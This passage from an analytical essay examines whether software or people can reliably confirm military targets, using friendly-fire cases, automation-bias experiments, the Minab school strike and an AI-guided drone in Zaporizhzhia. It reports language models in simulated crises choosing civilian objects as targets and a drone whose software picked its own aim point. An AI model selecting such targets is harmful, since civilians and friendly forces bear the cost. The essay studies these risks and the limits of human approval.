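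Identifying a target by its location fails when friendly forces stray into the area or the drone strays out of it. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could develop a fault on the way and threaten friendly forces or civilians. Something similar may have happened when two Ukrainian drones hit the oil facility in Latvia.

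Machines have a better chance of confirming a target when it is an aircraft, because most friendly aircraft answer IFF queries and follow a plan. Software can compare a track with every scheduled flight in the region at once. But it needs a complete schedule, which the F-15 pilots over northern Iraq did not have.

### Judging whether an attack is lawful now

In the tests above, the software had to name a type of vehicle or separate people from vehicles. It did not have to recognize whether a person was surrendering, wounded or carrying a stretcher. Finding every person in every frame would therefore not show a commander which of them the law protects. A person's protected status can also change after launch, so the weapon would have to keep checking until impact and be able to break off the attack.

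Today's drones don't try to confirm targets. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that their software compares camera images with stored examples and steers towards a match, without understanding the situation as an operator does. Salon reports that when a Russian drone hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, the software chose only the aim point.

Large language models can discuss context, and a few researchers have tested how they apply the law. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three models as commanders in 90 simulated crises. All three chose civilian objects as targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. The models, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may do far better. They also worked from written descriptions, whereas a weapon would first have to establish the facts, such as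 whether a family is in the building. Better legal reasoning cannot make up for facts that the sensors miss.

For some targets, identifying the type is nearly enough to confirm them. A ballistic missile has no crew, cannot surrender and is not a civilian vehicle, so if software can recognise one reliably, the main remaining checks are whose it is and where the debris will fall. Confirming a soldier in a trench as a target requires all three judgements.

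### Why 99 per cent is not enough

Suppose an air-defence network follows 10,000 tracks in a week, of which 50 are hostile and 9,950 are friendly or civilian. A classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time on both kinds would flag as hostile, on average, 49.5 of the hostile tracks and 99.5 of the others. Only about a third of the flagged tracks would be hostile, so a crew that fired at every one would shoot at about two friends or civilians for each enemy.

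The classifier is 99 per cent accurate, but harmless tracks outnumber hostile ones by 199 to 1, so even the small share of harmless tracks it wrongly flags is a large number. If 5,000 of the 10,000 tracks were hostile, 99 per cent of the flags would be right. A commander who knows a weapon's accuracy but not the traffic around it cannot judge how far to trust a flag.

Real threats made up a smaller share of the air traffic in Iraq in 2003 than in the invented week. A classifier of this quality, checking each of the 41,000 coalition flights once, would have wrongly flagged about 410 of them along with the nine ballistic missiles. Only about 2 per cent of its flags would have been right, a far lower share than the Patriots achieved.

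### What a second confirmation adds

The usual remedy is to require a second check before firing. Suppose this check is as good as the first and independent of it, meaning that it is no more likely to fail on a track the first check got wrong than on any other track. It then passes 49 of the hostile tracks and only one of the 99.5 false flags, leaving about 50 flags, 98 per cent of which are hostile.

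If both checks fail for the same reason, the gain from using two disappears. The table shows how the gain shrinks as the checks share more of their errors, with each check still right 99 per cent of the time by itself.

| Share of the first check's errors that the second repeats for the same reason | Hostile tracks flagged by both | Other tracks flagged by both | Share of flags that are hostile |
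|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 1.0 | 98% |
| A tenth | 49.1 | 10.8 | 82% |
| Half | 49.3 | 50.2 | 50% |
| All | 49.5 | 99.5 | 33% |

If the checks share even a tenth of their errors, mistaken flags rise from one to nearly eleven. A rule that requires "two confirmations" without specifying how they must differ could therefore leave a commander with any number of mistaken flags between those in the top and bottom rows.

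Two different pieces of software may share the same weaknesses. Shaya compared a network first trained on ordinary photographs with a network of a different design trained on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicles hidden, the two still identified 63 and 68 per cent of them on the 40-type test, far more than chance, so both were relying on the background. Both also did badly in new scenes, where the radar-trained network scored only 16.8 per cent. Shaya did not measure how often the two erred on the same image, so the overlap could be small or large. Until someone measures it, a commander should not count their agreement as two confirmations.

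People have made the same mistake without any software. Before the F/A-18 was shot down, two Patriot batteries reported matching missile tracks, possibly because the same interference affected both. The wingman over northern Iraq had confirmed only that there were two helicopters.

The value of IFF as a second check depends on whether the classifier has already used it. If all 50 hostile aircraft in the example are silent when queried, and 2 per cent of the others are silent too because of faults or wrong codes, there are 199 harmless silent tracks, and a silent track has only a one in five chance of being hostile. When an independent classifier is used as well, about 50 hostile tracks and two others are both silent and flagged, so 96 per cent of those are hostile. But if the classifier already treats a missing reply as a sign of hostility, as the software that misclassified the Tornado did,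 a crew that then checks IFF and finds no reply gains no new evidence.

Requiring a second check also lets more enemies through. With checks this good, the loss is only about half a hostile track out of 50. If each check recognised only 80 per cent of hostile tracks, one check would catch 40 of the 50, and two independent checks would catch 32.

A better rule would name sources that are unlikely to fail together, such as a radar track and a flight plan held by another headquarters, or a thermal image and a report from troops who can see the vehicle. It would also forbid counting the same evidence twice. Such a rule would be harder to write than "two confirmations" and would take longer to satisfy.

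### Three F-15s and an F-16

A machine can be worth using even if it makes mistakes, because it should be compared with the people who would otherwise do the job. Those people made two serious mistakes with American fighters in 2026.

On 2 March, the third day of the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es over Kuwait during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. CENTCOM's account does not identify what fired, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still lists the jets only as destroyed by friendly fire.

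The remaining details come from press reports. People familiar with the matter suspected that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down the jets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A US official told The Wall Street Journal that a single F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles at the three jets, according to NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*. An unverified video appears to show one of the shots being fired from close enough for the pilot to have seen the F-15E. Nobody has said publicly whether the American jets were answering IFF queries. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) did not rule out a deliberate act.

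If it was a mistake, the Kuwaiti pilot's expectations may explain it better than what the pilot could see. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before, and a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian jets the same week. A former F/A-18 pilot suggested that a ground controller might have "talked" the Kuwaiti pilot on to the F-15Es, and that the pilot then saw what they wanted to see, but found even that barely plausible (The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026)). If the pilot had already decided that the whole group of jets was Iranian, one error could account for all three shootdowns. The War Zone considers it highly improbable that anyone would make the same identification error three times, but that reasoning treats the three identifications as separate judgements. Two checks on a target similarly amount to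 one if they share a cause of error.

Less is known about the F-16 lost near Hormuz on 4 December. Central Command has made a preliminary finding that another US aircraft was responsible, and Slayton notes that a full investigation is under way. The command has not identified the other aircraft's type or weapon. Iran's military, citing its own air-defence systems, claimed that the other aircraft was also an F-16, according to Arab News' *Iran’s military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash*. An Iranian news agency had first claimed that Iran shot the jet down, but withdrew the claim.

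These cases show that trained people with modern equipment still misidentify friendly jets, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate, because there is no public figure for how many friendly aircraft the same pilots and crews correctly let pass. Some such errors also had causes beyond the crew's judgement. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation of the Gettysburg, the cruiser that shot down an F/A-18 in 2024, found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Software that depended on the same failed equipment would have lacked the same information.

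### What throws machines off, and what throws people off

Software becomes less accurate in new surroundings, in ways that a person might not anticipate. A change in viewing angle alone reduced the accuracy of Shaya's network, which averaged 57 per cent when the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees from the nearest one in training, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Someone who knows a truck well can usually recognise it on another road or from a higher window. People are misled more by what they expect to see, as the F-15 pilots over northern Iraq were.

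Software also has trouble with vehicles missing from its reference images. At the 45-degree gap, Shaya's network correctly named 22.4 per cent of images when it had no references from that angle for any type. When it had such references for all but a few types, its accuracy on those few fell to 9.0 per cent, because it assigned most of their images to the types that had references. An army could therefore add pictures of enemy vehicles to a drone's library and make the drone more likely to mistake an ally's new truck for one of them. A person can say "I don't recognise that", although the F-15 pilots did not. Software needs a way to report the same thing, and a rule that it holds fire when it does.

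Bad weather can erase most of the benefit of extra training. Van Woerden and colleagues covered their photographs with increasing amounts of artificial snow. Light training on military vehicles raised one model's accuracy on clear images from 55.6 to 88.0 per cent. Averaged over all amounts of snow, the model kept only 36 per cent of its clear-image accuracy, compared with 54 per cent before the training. Multiplying the figures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30 per cent before training and 32 per cent after, a gain of about two points compared with 32 on clear images.

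The pattern of cover mattered as well as the amount. With about 80 per cent of the picture hidden, one of the models lost 60 points of accuracy when the cover was scattered like rain, but only 22 when it came in solid bars. The software may therefore identify a vehicle half hidden by a wall more easily than one in the open during a storm.

Neither people nor machines are clearly better at resisting deception. CSIS argues that recognition software can identify targets despite decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but needs constant new data as the enemy adapts. Between updates, a trick that works on one drone should work on the whole fleet. A tired crew that badly wants to find a missile launcher may also fail to suspect a decoy.

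Missing IFF replies are the one problem where software could have a clear advantage over people. Engineers can set it never to treat a missing reply as evidence of hostility, and it will apply that setting as strictly during an attack as in an exercise. A former Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that even if the F-15Es' transponders had been off, that would not have justified firing at them. Every fighter pilot learns this, but it is harder to follow the morning after a deadly attack. If engineers get the setting wrong, though, the software will consistently treat friendly forces that don't reply as enemies.

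According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the US Army's later instructions for the Patriot separate targets by how hard they are to confirm. Crews must engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles manually, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. They typically engage ballistic missiles in automatic mode, and may also use it against anti-radiation missiles, the type of missile the software mistook the Tornado for.

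### Tests that would settle the question

The most useful test of whether a machine can confirm a target would give the same recorded tracks to trained crews, to the software, and to crews using the software, with friendly, civilian and hostile objects in realistic proportions. It would count friendly and civilian objects flagged as hostile separately from missed enemies. Ordinary accuracy scores will not settle the question. Liezenga and colleagues point out that nobody has established what "reasonable performance" means in a military setting. The crews' results would provide a standard.

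For 98 per cent of flags to be right in the 10,000-track example, a single classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 harmless tracks. To show that error rate with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need to run the classifier on about 30,000 harmless tracks without a false flag, and they could not count neighbouring frames of the same video as separate tracks. Alblas and colleagues had 289 images from Ukraine. They warn that nobody can test every possible picture, and that buyers of outside software may not know what it was trained on.

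| Task | What the test should include | Result that would support machine confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the type | Places, angles and weather that the makers did not choose, and vehicles missing from the library | No more mistaken flags than trained crews make on the same recordings |
| Tell friend from enemy | Both sides using the same vehicles, broken transponders, incomplete flight plans, and decoys built by people who have studied the software | Few mistaken flags, and a measured overlap between the errors of separate checks |
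| Judge lawfulness now | Actors who surrender, fall wounded or carry stretchers, some of them after the weapon has chosen its target | The weapon breaks off in time at least as often as a crew would |

If a weapon passed tests of identifying a target's type and telling friend from enemy in places its makers had never seen, Ramos's doubts about sensors would be much weaker for vehicles and aircraft. The case for human approval would then rest on responsibility and unforeseen errors. A weapon that passed only in familiar places could still be useful if it were restricted to them. If it recognised tanks reliably but kept attacking actors with their hands up, the result would support a ban on autonomous attacks on people, as the Red Cross proposes, but not on autonomous attacks on tanks.

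## Does approval by a person or a higher command catch the error?

Software will sometimes propose a friend or a civilian as a target, and a commander who requires approval before each shot is relying on the approver to notice. The approver can help only by refusing shots that would otherwise have gone ahead, and has to pick out the mistaken ones. Suppose software proposes 200 attacks, 20 of them on the wrong target. An approver who refuses half at random leaves about 90 correct attacks and 10 mistaken ones, so a tenth of the attacks are still mistakes, just as if the unit had fired half as often without an approver.

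To catch an error that the crew or the software missed, the approver needs information that the crew or the software has not already used. The approver also needs time to examine it, which a planned strike allows but a ballistic missile mostly does not. Finally, the approver needs enough skill to see when a label doesn't fit the data. Hawley found that many Patriot crews lacked this skill.

Finally, approvers need to be free to refuse. An officer who refuses a shot at a real missile may be killed or disgraced, whereas Central Command excused the crew that shot down the Tornado because it had fired in "perceived self-defense". These uneven consequences give an approver in doubt a good reason to approve.

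### Asking a more senior command

A higher command usually knows more about the wider situation but less about the target. It may know which aircraft are due back and which convoys are on the road, but it relies on other people's descriptions of the target, and each report leaves something out. For example, an operator may see a contact giving an odd, intermittent reply and tell a supervisor that it is unknown and inbound. If the supervisor then tells the captain that a missile is coming, the captain doesn't hear about the operator's doubt. Over Serbia in 1999, headquarters supplied the coordinates of a supposed radar, and only the crew watching the camera picture could see that a church was there.

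The senior command also has to be reachable. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. According to Iran's accident report, the crew had moved the launcher without realigning its radar, so an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be flying towards the capital. The operator reported the contact, but the message did not reach the command centre, and the operator fired without the required permission. Canada and Ukraine have criticised this account as incomplete. If it is right, nothing in the launcher prevented the operator from firing without permission.

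### From control to supervision

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) studied that shootdown alongside the Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the loss of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014. They also catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems. They found that as designers gave more tasks to machines, operators moved from active control to passive supervision and were left with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Such an operator has little to do for most of a shift, but then has to judge within seconds whether the software has made a mistake, often by looking at the software's own display.

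Bode and Watts call this control meaningless in two senses. During an engagement, the system works too fast and does too much for anyone to deliberate. Over the years, automating more tasks has also left operators with less to decide.

Accidents and expert criticism led to some changes in how crews operated these weapons, but Bode and Watts found no fundamental reassessment of whether to keep automating them. For example, the Army retrained its Patriot crews and told them to engage aircraft manually, but kept the automatic mode for ballistic missiles. An air-defence officer could answer that the Army did reassess the automatic mode and was right to keep it for mass attacks, as Hawley also thinks.

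The four cases are all failures, so they show how supervision fails but not how often. A study of cases in which operators held fire on a friendly aircraft, as Alpha Battery's officers did in 2003, might reflect better on human operators, but few armies publish such cases.

Bode and Watts support a treaty on autonomous weapons, and they worry that years of weak supervision have led governments to accept it as adequate human control. They want international law to require that anyone who controls such a weapon understand how it chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, understand the situation around it, and be able to question its output. The crew of the Gettysburg fell short on all three in December 2024. Bode and Watts consider rigorous training necessary but not sufficient.

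### Who knew what around the Gettysburg

The captain of the cruiser Gettysburg directed air defence for the whole carrier strike group on the night the ship fired at two returning F/A-18s. A few hours earlier, the group had launched its first strikes on the Houthis. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected.

The crew knew little about the night's plan. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning the strikes. A shortage of supply ships had reduced a ten-day joint exercise to two days. When the command told some of the strike jets to help hunt drones, the captain was surprised and called superiors to raise concerns.

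As the jets came back to land, a new watch was taking over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs the ship's weapons. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. The radar aircraft overhead had a fault, and so did the cruiser's IFF system. The information that could have prevented the shots was spread across the strike group:

| Who | What they knew or saw | What went wrong |
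|---|---|---|
| Sailors who had seen the IFF system fail | It had broken down repeatedly during the deployment | The warning did not reach the watch on duty |
| The cruiser's watch team | Two contacts marked "unknown" | They thought every friendly jet had landed, and took the contacts for cruise missiles |
| The strike group's lawyer | Friendly markings on a track that others had labelled a missile | The lawyer noticed only in the minute of the shots |
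| Somebody on a voice circuit | "Stop shooting at us" | The cruiser had already fired |
| The admiral's officer on watch | Reports that the cruiser might be firing at friendly jets | The officer gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes |

The captain approved the shots based on information that seemed consistent. According to Air Force Times, investigators described the underlying mistake as an "expectation and false belief" that IFF (identification friend or foe) and Link 16, the radio network ships and jets use to share their positions, were working. Two contacts heading towards the carrier without friendly identification would have been alarming if both systems had worked, but both were working poorly, so the missing identification was very weak evidence that the contacts were hostile.

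TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the investigators still held the captain responsible, because he could have learned about the faulty equipment and the poorly prepared crew and made allowances for them. They judged the decision wrong given the "totality of information available" to him. The Washington Times (2025) adds that the watch should have known from "multiple data points" that the jets were friendly.

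The ship also had an automatic safeguard. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers with the same Aegis combat system, described it in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* while the inquiry was still under way. Before launch, the ship sends an encrypted IFF query, and the software blocks firing at anything that returns the correct reply. That night, the safeguard and the captain both relied on the same faulty equipment, which weakened both checks.

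### Why nobody stopped the second shot

The Navy expects sailors to challenge a mistaken order until somebody listens, a practice it calls forceful backup. Its investigators concluded that sailors on watch throughout the group knew enough, early enough, to prevent the shots but did not speak up in this way, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of backup on the cruiser as a cause, along with too little joint training and poor cohesion across the group.

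Eyer's unnamed sources give examples of weak backup. One operator had received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landed, but did not object when the jet reappeared on radar and somebody called it a missile. Another had recognised the jet's radar emissions and reported them by pressing a button, but the report got stuck in the computer. Somebody on the carrier said over the air-defence circuit that the aircraft was friendly, but not insistently enough for the cruiser's crew to act on it. The Navy's heavily redacted report does not confirm these details, though they fit its conclusions.

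The admiral's staff could only veto a shot. According to Eyer, the strike group commander watches the fight and can overrule the air-defence commander at any moment, but the air-defence commander does not need permission to fire. Anyone on the staff who was confused and said nothing therefore let the shot go ahead. The investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot, but there was little time, since the cruiser launched both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. by the Navy's clock. The crew of the second jet switched on their afterburners, and the missile passed a plane length or two behind them.

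If the cruiser had needed the admiral's permission to fire, confusion on the staff would have delayed the shots. It would also have delayed shots at the real cruise missiles the Houthis had been firing that night.

Afterwards the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis system and started 15 training initiatives. It found that the IFF problem affected other types of ship as well as cruisers. The captain left the ship about a month later, and the Navy has not said what discipline anyone received. An early report in The New York Sun (2025) said that the group commander had handed the cruiser's air-defence role to a destroyer, which would have limited one ship's authority to engage targets. None of the announced changes altered who had to approve a shot, though the Navy blacked out many of the report's conclusions.

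### Experiments with mistaken advice

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators also faulted sailors for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Psychologists have been measuring that tendency since the 1990s. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer aid that pointed out problems. When the aid missed a problem, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about two-thirds of the time, even though they knew the gauges were reliable.

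The same psychologists and a colleague later compared people working alone with crews of two and found that the pairs did no better. Warning people about automation bias reduced the number of wrong recommendations they followed, but not the number of problems they missed when the aid did not alert them. In another experiment, people who had to account for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both types.

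Given the result for pairs, a commander who adds a second approver could let more mistakes through. Suppose one careful reviewer catches 80 per cent of mistakes, so that four of the 20 mistaken proposals in the earlier example get through. Two equally careful reviewers whose errors are independent would let through fewer than one. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only half, five get through, one more than with a single reviewer.

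In a 2007 study by Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman, eighteen people in a simulated command post matched friendly artillery to enemy targets, using software that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. The more reliable software's mistakes harmed performance more when it recommended a decision than when it only organised the information, presumably because people had stopped checking recommendations that were usually right.

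In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked people to tell enemies from civilians in a simulated drone mission. People saw the pictures briefly and had to decide from memory whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, which was random. When it disagreed with them, they changed their minds in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 because they had no indication that the robot's opinion was worthless.

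Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest of these experiments, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore lead some approvers to rely on AI too much. But the participants were members of the public, and their mistakes put no lives at risk.

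Experts can also accept a machine's errors. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with training in AI, six written cases to diagnose with advice from a chatbot. One group received sound advice and had an accuracy of 85 per cent. The other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and its accuracy was about 73 per cent. The doctors could have rejected the bad advice but often did not. The trial had no group working without advice, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

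In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Those who had to supply the correct answer whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions than those who did not. Financial rewards for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI found more errors than people who liked it.

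In a broader review published in 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Where people had been better than the AI at the task, the combination did better than either alone. This suggests that a commander should expect the most from an approver who is good at something the software is bad at, such as knowing where the allied engineers are working that day.

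### The school in Minab

The operators in most of these experiments, like the crew of the Gettysburg, had little time. But the people who approved the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab were targeting a fixed building in a campaign whose start date the United States chose. American missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. Estimates of the number of children killed range from about 120 to 168, the figure given by Iranian state media.

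American records listed the school as part of a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The building had once belonged to the compound, but by 2016 satellite images showed a fence between the two and a separate entrance to the school. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but none updated the database. An Air Force general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted the results in April. The Pentagon has not published them, so most of what is known comes from unnamed officials.

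CNN reported in July that the targeting system also contained warnings that some Iranian records were out of date and needed review. According to Straight Arrow News' summary of the report, *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, three sources said that senior commanders approved some of the flagged targets anyway, and two said the commanders did so for "expediency". *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that staff had updated the records of mobile and more dangerous targets first, which left fixed sites such as the school largely unchecked.

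These accounts are compatible. The analyst's note never reached the commanders, so they may not have known that the building was a school. But if CNN's sources are right, they had been warned that the building's use was unknown, which was reason enough to refuse approval or at least ask for a new picture.

The organisation around the approvers made refusal less likely. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one after Hegseth's cuts, though the command later restored a few posts. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials said this pace had reduced the time for checks. An approver who withheld approval for a strike on one building would have delayed a campaign that the command was trying to speed up.

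### Did AI play a part?

Central Command confirmed in March that it was using AI tools against Iran, but did not say whether it had used them on the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether the Maven Smart System had identified the target and whether a person had verified it, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines data from many sources, picks out possible targets and passes them to commanders. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that AI tools such as Anthropic's Claude also helped flag potential targets during the war.

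Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* cites officials who said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to spot old or conflicting intelligence. Maven did not do so before the strike. The officials had no evidence that it malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports Palantir's reply that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies". The company has since built tools that recheck old intelligence.

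The mistake was therefore in a database that people maintained, and it was there years before the war. AI probably contributed by speeding up work on the list and giving staff the impression that something else was checking it. Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions". That appears to be true of Minab, but critics can answer that those decisions did not protect the school.

Witnesses at a hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that a person's approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, and that targeting may outpace people's ability to verify it, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives, held the hearing, titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The witnesses came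 from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university, and the witness list included nobody from the Pentagon or its suppliers.

The warning is sound but limited. A log entry shows that somebody approved a target, but not what they looked at. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each proposed target in Gaza told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that the check was mainly to make sure the target was a man. That could catch the software's error if it had picked out a woman, but not if it had mistaken a civilian man for a fighter. Israel's military disputes such accounts.

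Minab is a stronger argument for improving the approval step than for removing it, because a weapon working from the same database without anyone's approval would have hit the same building. The law makes commanders responsible for what they attack but, as Lyngaas notes, sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI. A commander who wants approval to be more than a signature has to specify what the approver must check.

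### When approval reduces errors

For fixed targets, the check could require a recent image and a written description of what it shows before anyone approves a strike on a building. An approver can apply that rule even without suspecting that the building is a school. On the Gettysburg, a comparable rule would have required the crew to ask the carrier how many of its jets were still in the air before firing at an unknown contact near the landing route. The display could also show beside each track whether IFF was working, so that nobody mistook a broken receiver for an aircraft that wasn't responding.

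The design of the approval step also matters. At Minab, commanders could apparently proceed past the warnings. Software could instead withhold an out-of-date target until somebody supplied the new image or a named senior officer recorded a reason for doing without it. The results from Beck and colleagues suggest that refusing should be easier than approving. Tired people will approve if approval takes one key press and refusal requires a written justification.

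Requiring approval from headquarters is worth the delay only when headquarters knows more than the crew and can answer in time. Even then, whoever can see the target should keep the right to refuse, as the crew over Serbia in effect did. Requiring both to agree adds a second check, provided they use different information.

Commanders can test whether approvers are paying attention. If the software is wrong in one of every 20 proposals on average and an approver accepts 20 in a row, there is a 36 per cent chance that all 20 were right. An approver who accepts 200 in a row has almost certainly let mistakes through. Airport security services test their staff by adding false images of weapons to the X-ray display. A command could add known false targets to its lists during exercises, with no weapon connected, and count how many the approvers catch.

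The results would be useful only if the command then treated refusals fairly. Officers who had good reasons but turned out to be wrong should face the same questions whether they fired or held fire. The Navy did not do this after the Stark and Vincennes incidents.

Some engagements can't meet these conditions. An approver who has ten seconds and sees only the label the weapon is using will rarely catch an error. A commander would then do better to restrict the area or the types of target beforehand, since those limits work even if nobody notices the mistake.

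## Can people outside the chain of command rely on the limits?

A crew that obeys an order to hold fire spares the people near its target even if they have never heard of the order. But a tanker captain who sails through the Strait of Hormuz because nearby warships are forbidden to fire at unknown contacts is relying on the order, and needs to know that it exists, what it covers and when it ends. Third parties seldom know any of this about a post-incident limit, which is usually an internal order. The commander keeps the details from the enemy, and so from everyone else, and can lift the order as quickly as it was issued.

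Allies are better placed to rely on the limits than ships' captains or civilians, because they can put an officer in the other force's headquarters, read its orders and warn their own pilots. Aid organisations sometimes get some of this access. The World Central Kitchen workers killed in Gaza in 2024 were on the road partly because they trusted the clearance their organisation had obtained from the Israeli army. A limit that outsiders trust but crews don't follow can be worse for those outsiders than no limit, because it draws them into danger.

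Publishing an order helps outsiders check whether forces comply with it, but does not make the order last. NATO released parts of McChrystal's 2009 directive on air strikes, so Afghan officials and the UN could compare subsequent strikes with it. Any later commander could still have rewritten the directive, much as a new US defence secretary began to dismantle the civilian-harm reforms that came after it.

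### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows that a rule about targets may do little to protect people near those targets. The drone's software had apparently selected a petrol station's propane tanks. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that the drone crashed into a wall and exploded before reaching the tanks, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men.

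The evidence that no person chose the final target is fairly strong, but it comes from one side in the war. According to Meduza (2026), the drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. Ukrainian investigators read the software on an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer and said it showed which objects the drone had been trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs that reporters took of two other drones. The reporters did not show any wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

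Even if the tanks had been a lawful target and the software had recognised them perfectly, the drone would still have hit the wall. In an invented example, 100 such drones fly at lawful targets in a town. Ten crash on the way, and the software picks the wrong object in five of the other 90 cases. A stricter confirmed-target rule might cut the five errors to one, but it would not prevent the ten crashes or stop the drones that hit the right object from throwing fragments at anyone nearby.

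Limits on place, warhead and timing deal with this harm directly. If fragments can kill within 20 metres, each explosion endangers about 1,260 square metres. With one person for every 100 square metres, that is about 13 people. A warhead with half the lethal radius endangers a quarter of the area, or about three people. If the attack also happens when a tenth as many people are about, the average falls below one. A limit on place would have to cover the drone's route as well as its target, since the wall was on the way. Designers could also fit a fuze that arms only in the last few metres, though a drone that crashed earlier would then leave an unexploded warhead in the street.

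These limits can make an attack fail. A small warhead may leave the target standing, and the target may move while the attacker waits for night. The limits also depend on the attacker wanting to spare civilians. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, as well as at recruitment centres. People in Zaporizhzhia can't rely on the internal orders of a force that chooses such targets. They would need a rule from outside that force and somebody able to enforce it.

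Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths, since the operators had selected a category of target and not a victim, and argues that criminal law has trouble with such cases because it focuses on intent. The argument is weaker here than it seems, since somebody chose that petrol station and a prosecutor could ask why. It is much stronger for a drone that searches a wide area after losing its link, when nobody may be able to establish afterwards what it detected. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned as much as they did partly because the Russians had not encrypted the computer.

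### The missionaries over Peru

Third parties can rely more on a limit when it is part of a published law, but the law may still not protect them. The United States had a legal limit on helping other countries shoot down suspected drug smugglers. In 1994, Justice Department lawyers advised that American officials who supplied tracking data for such attacks risked aiding a crime, because federal law forbids destroying civil aircraft. That October, Congress created an exception in section 1012 of its annual defence act.

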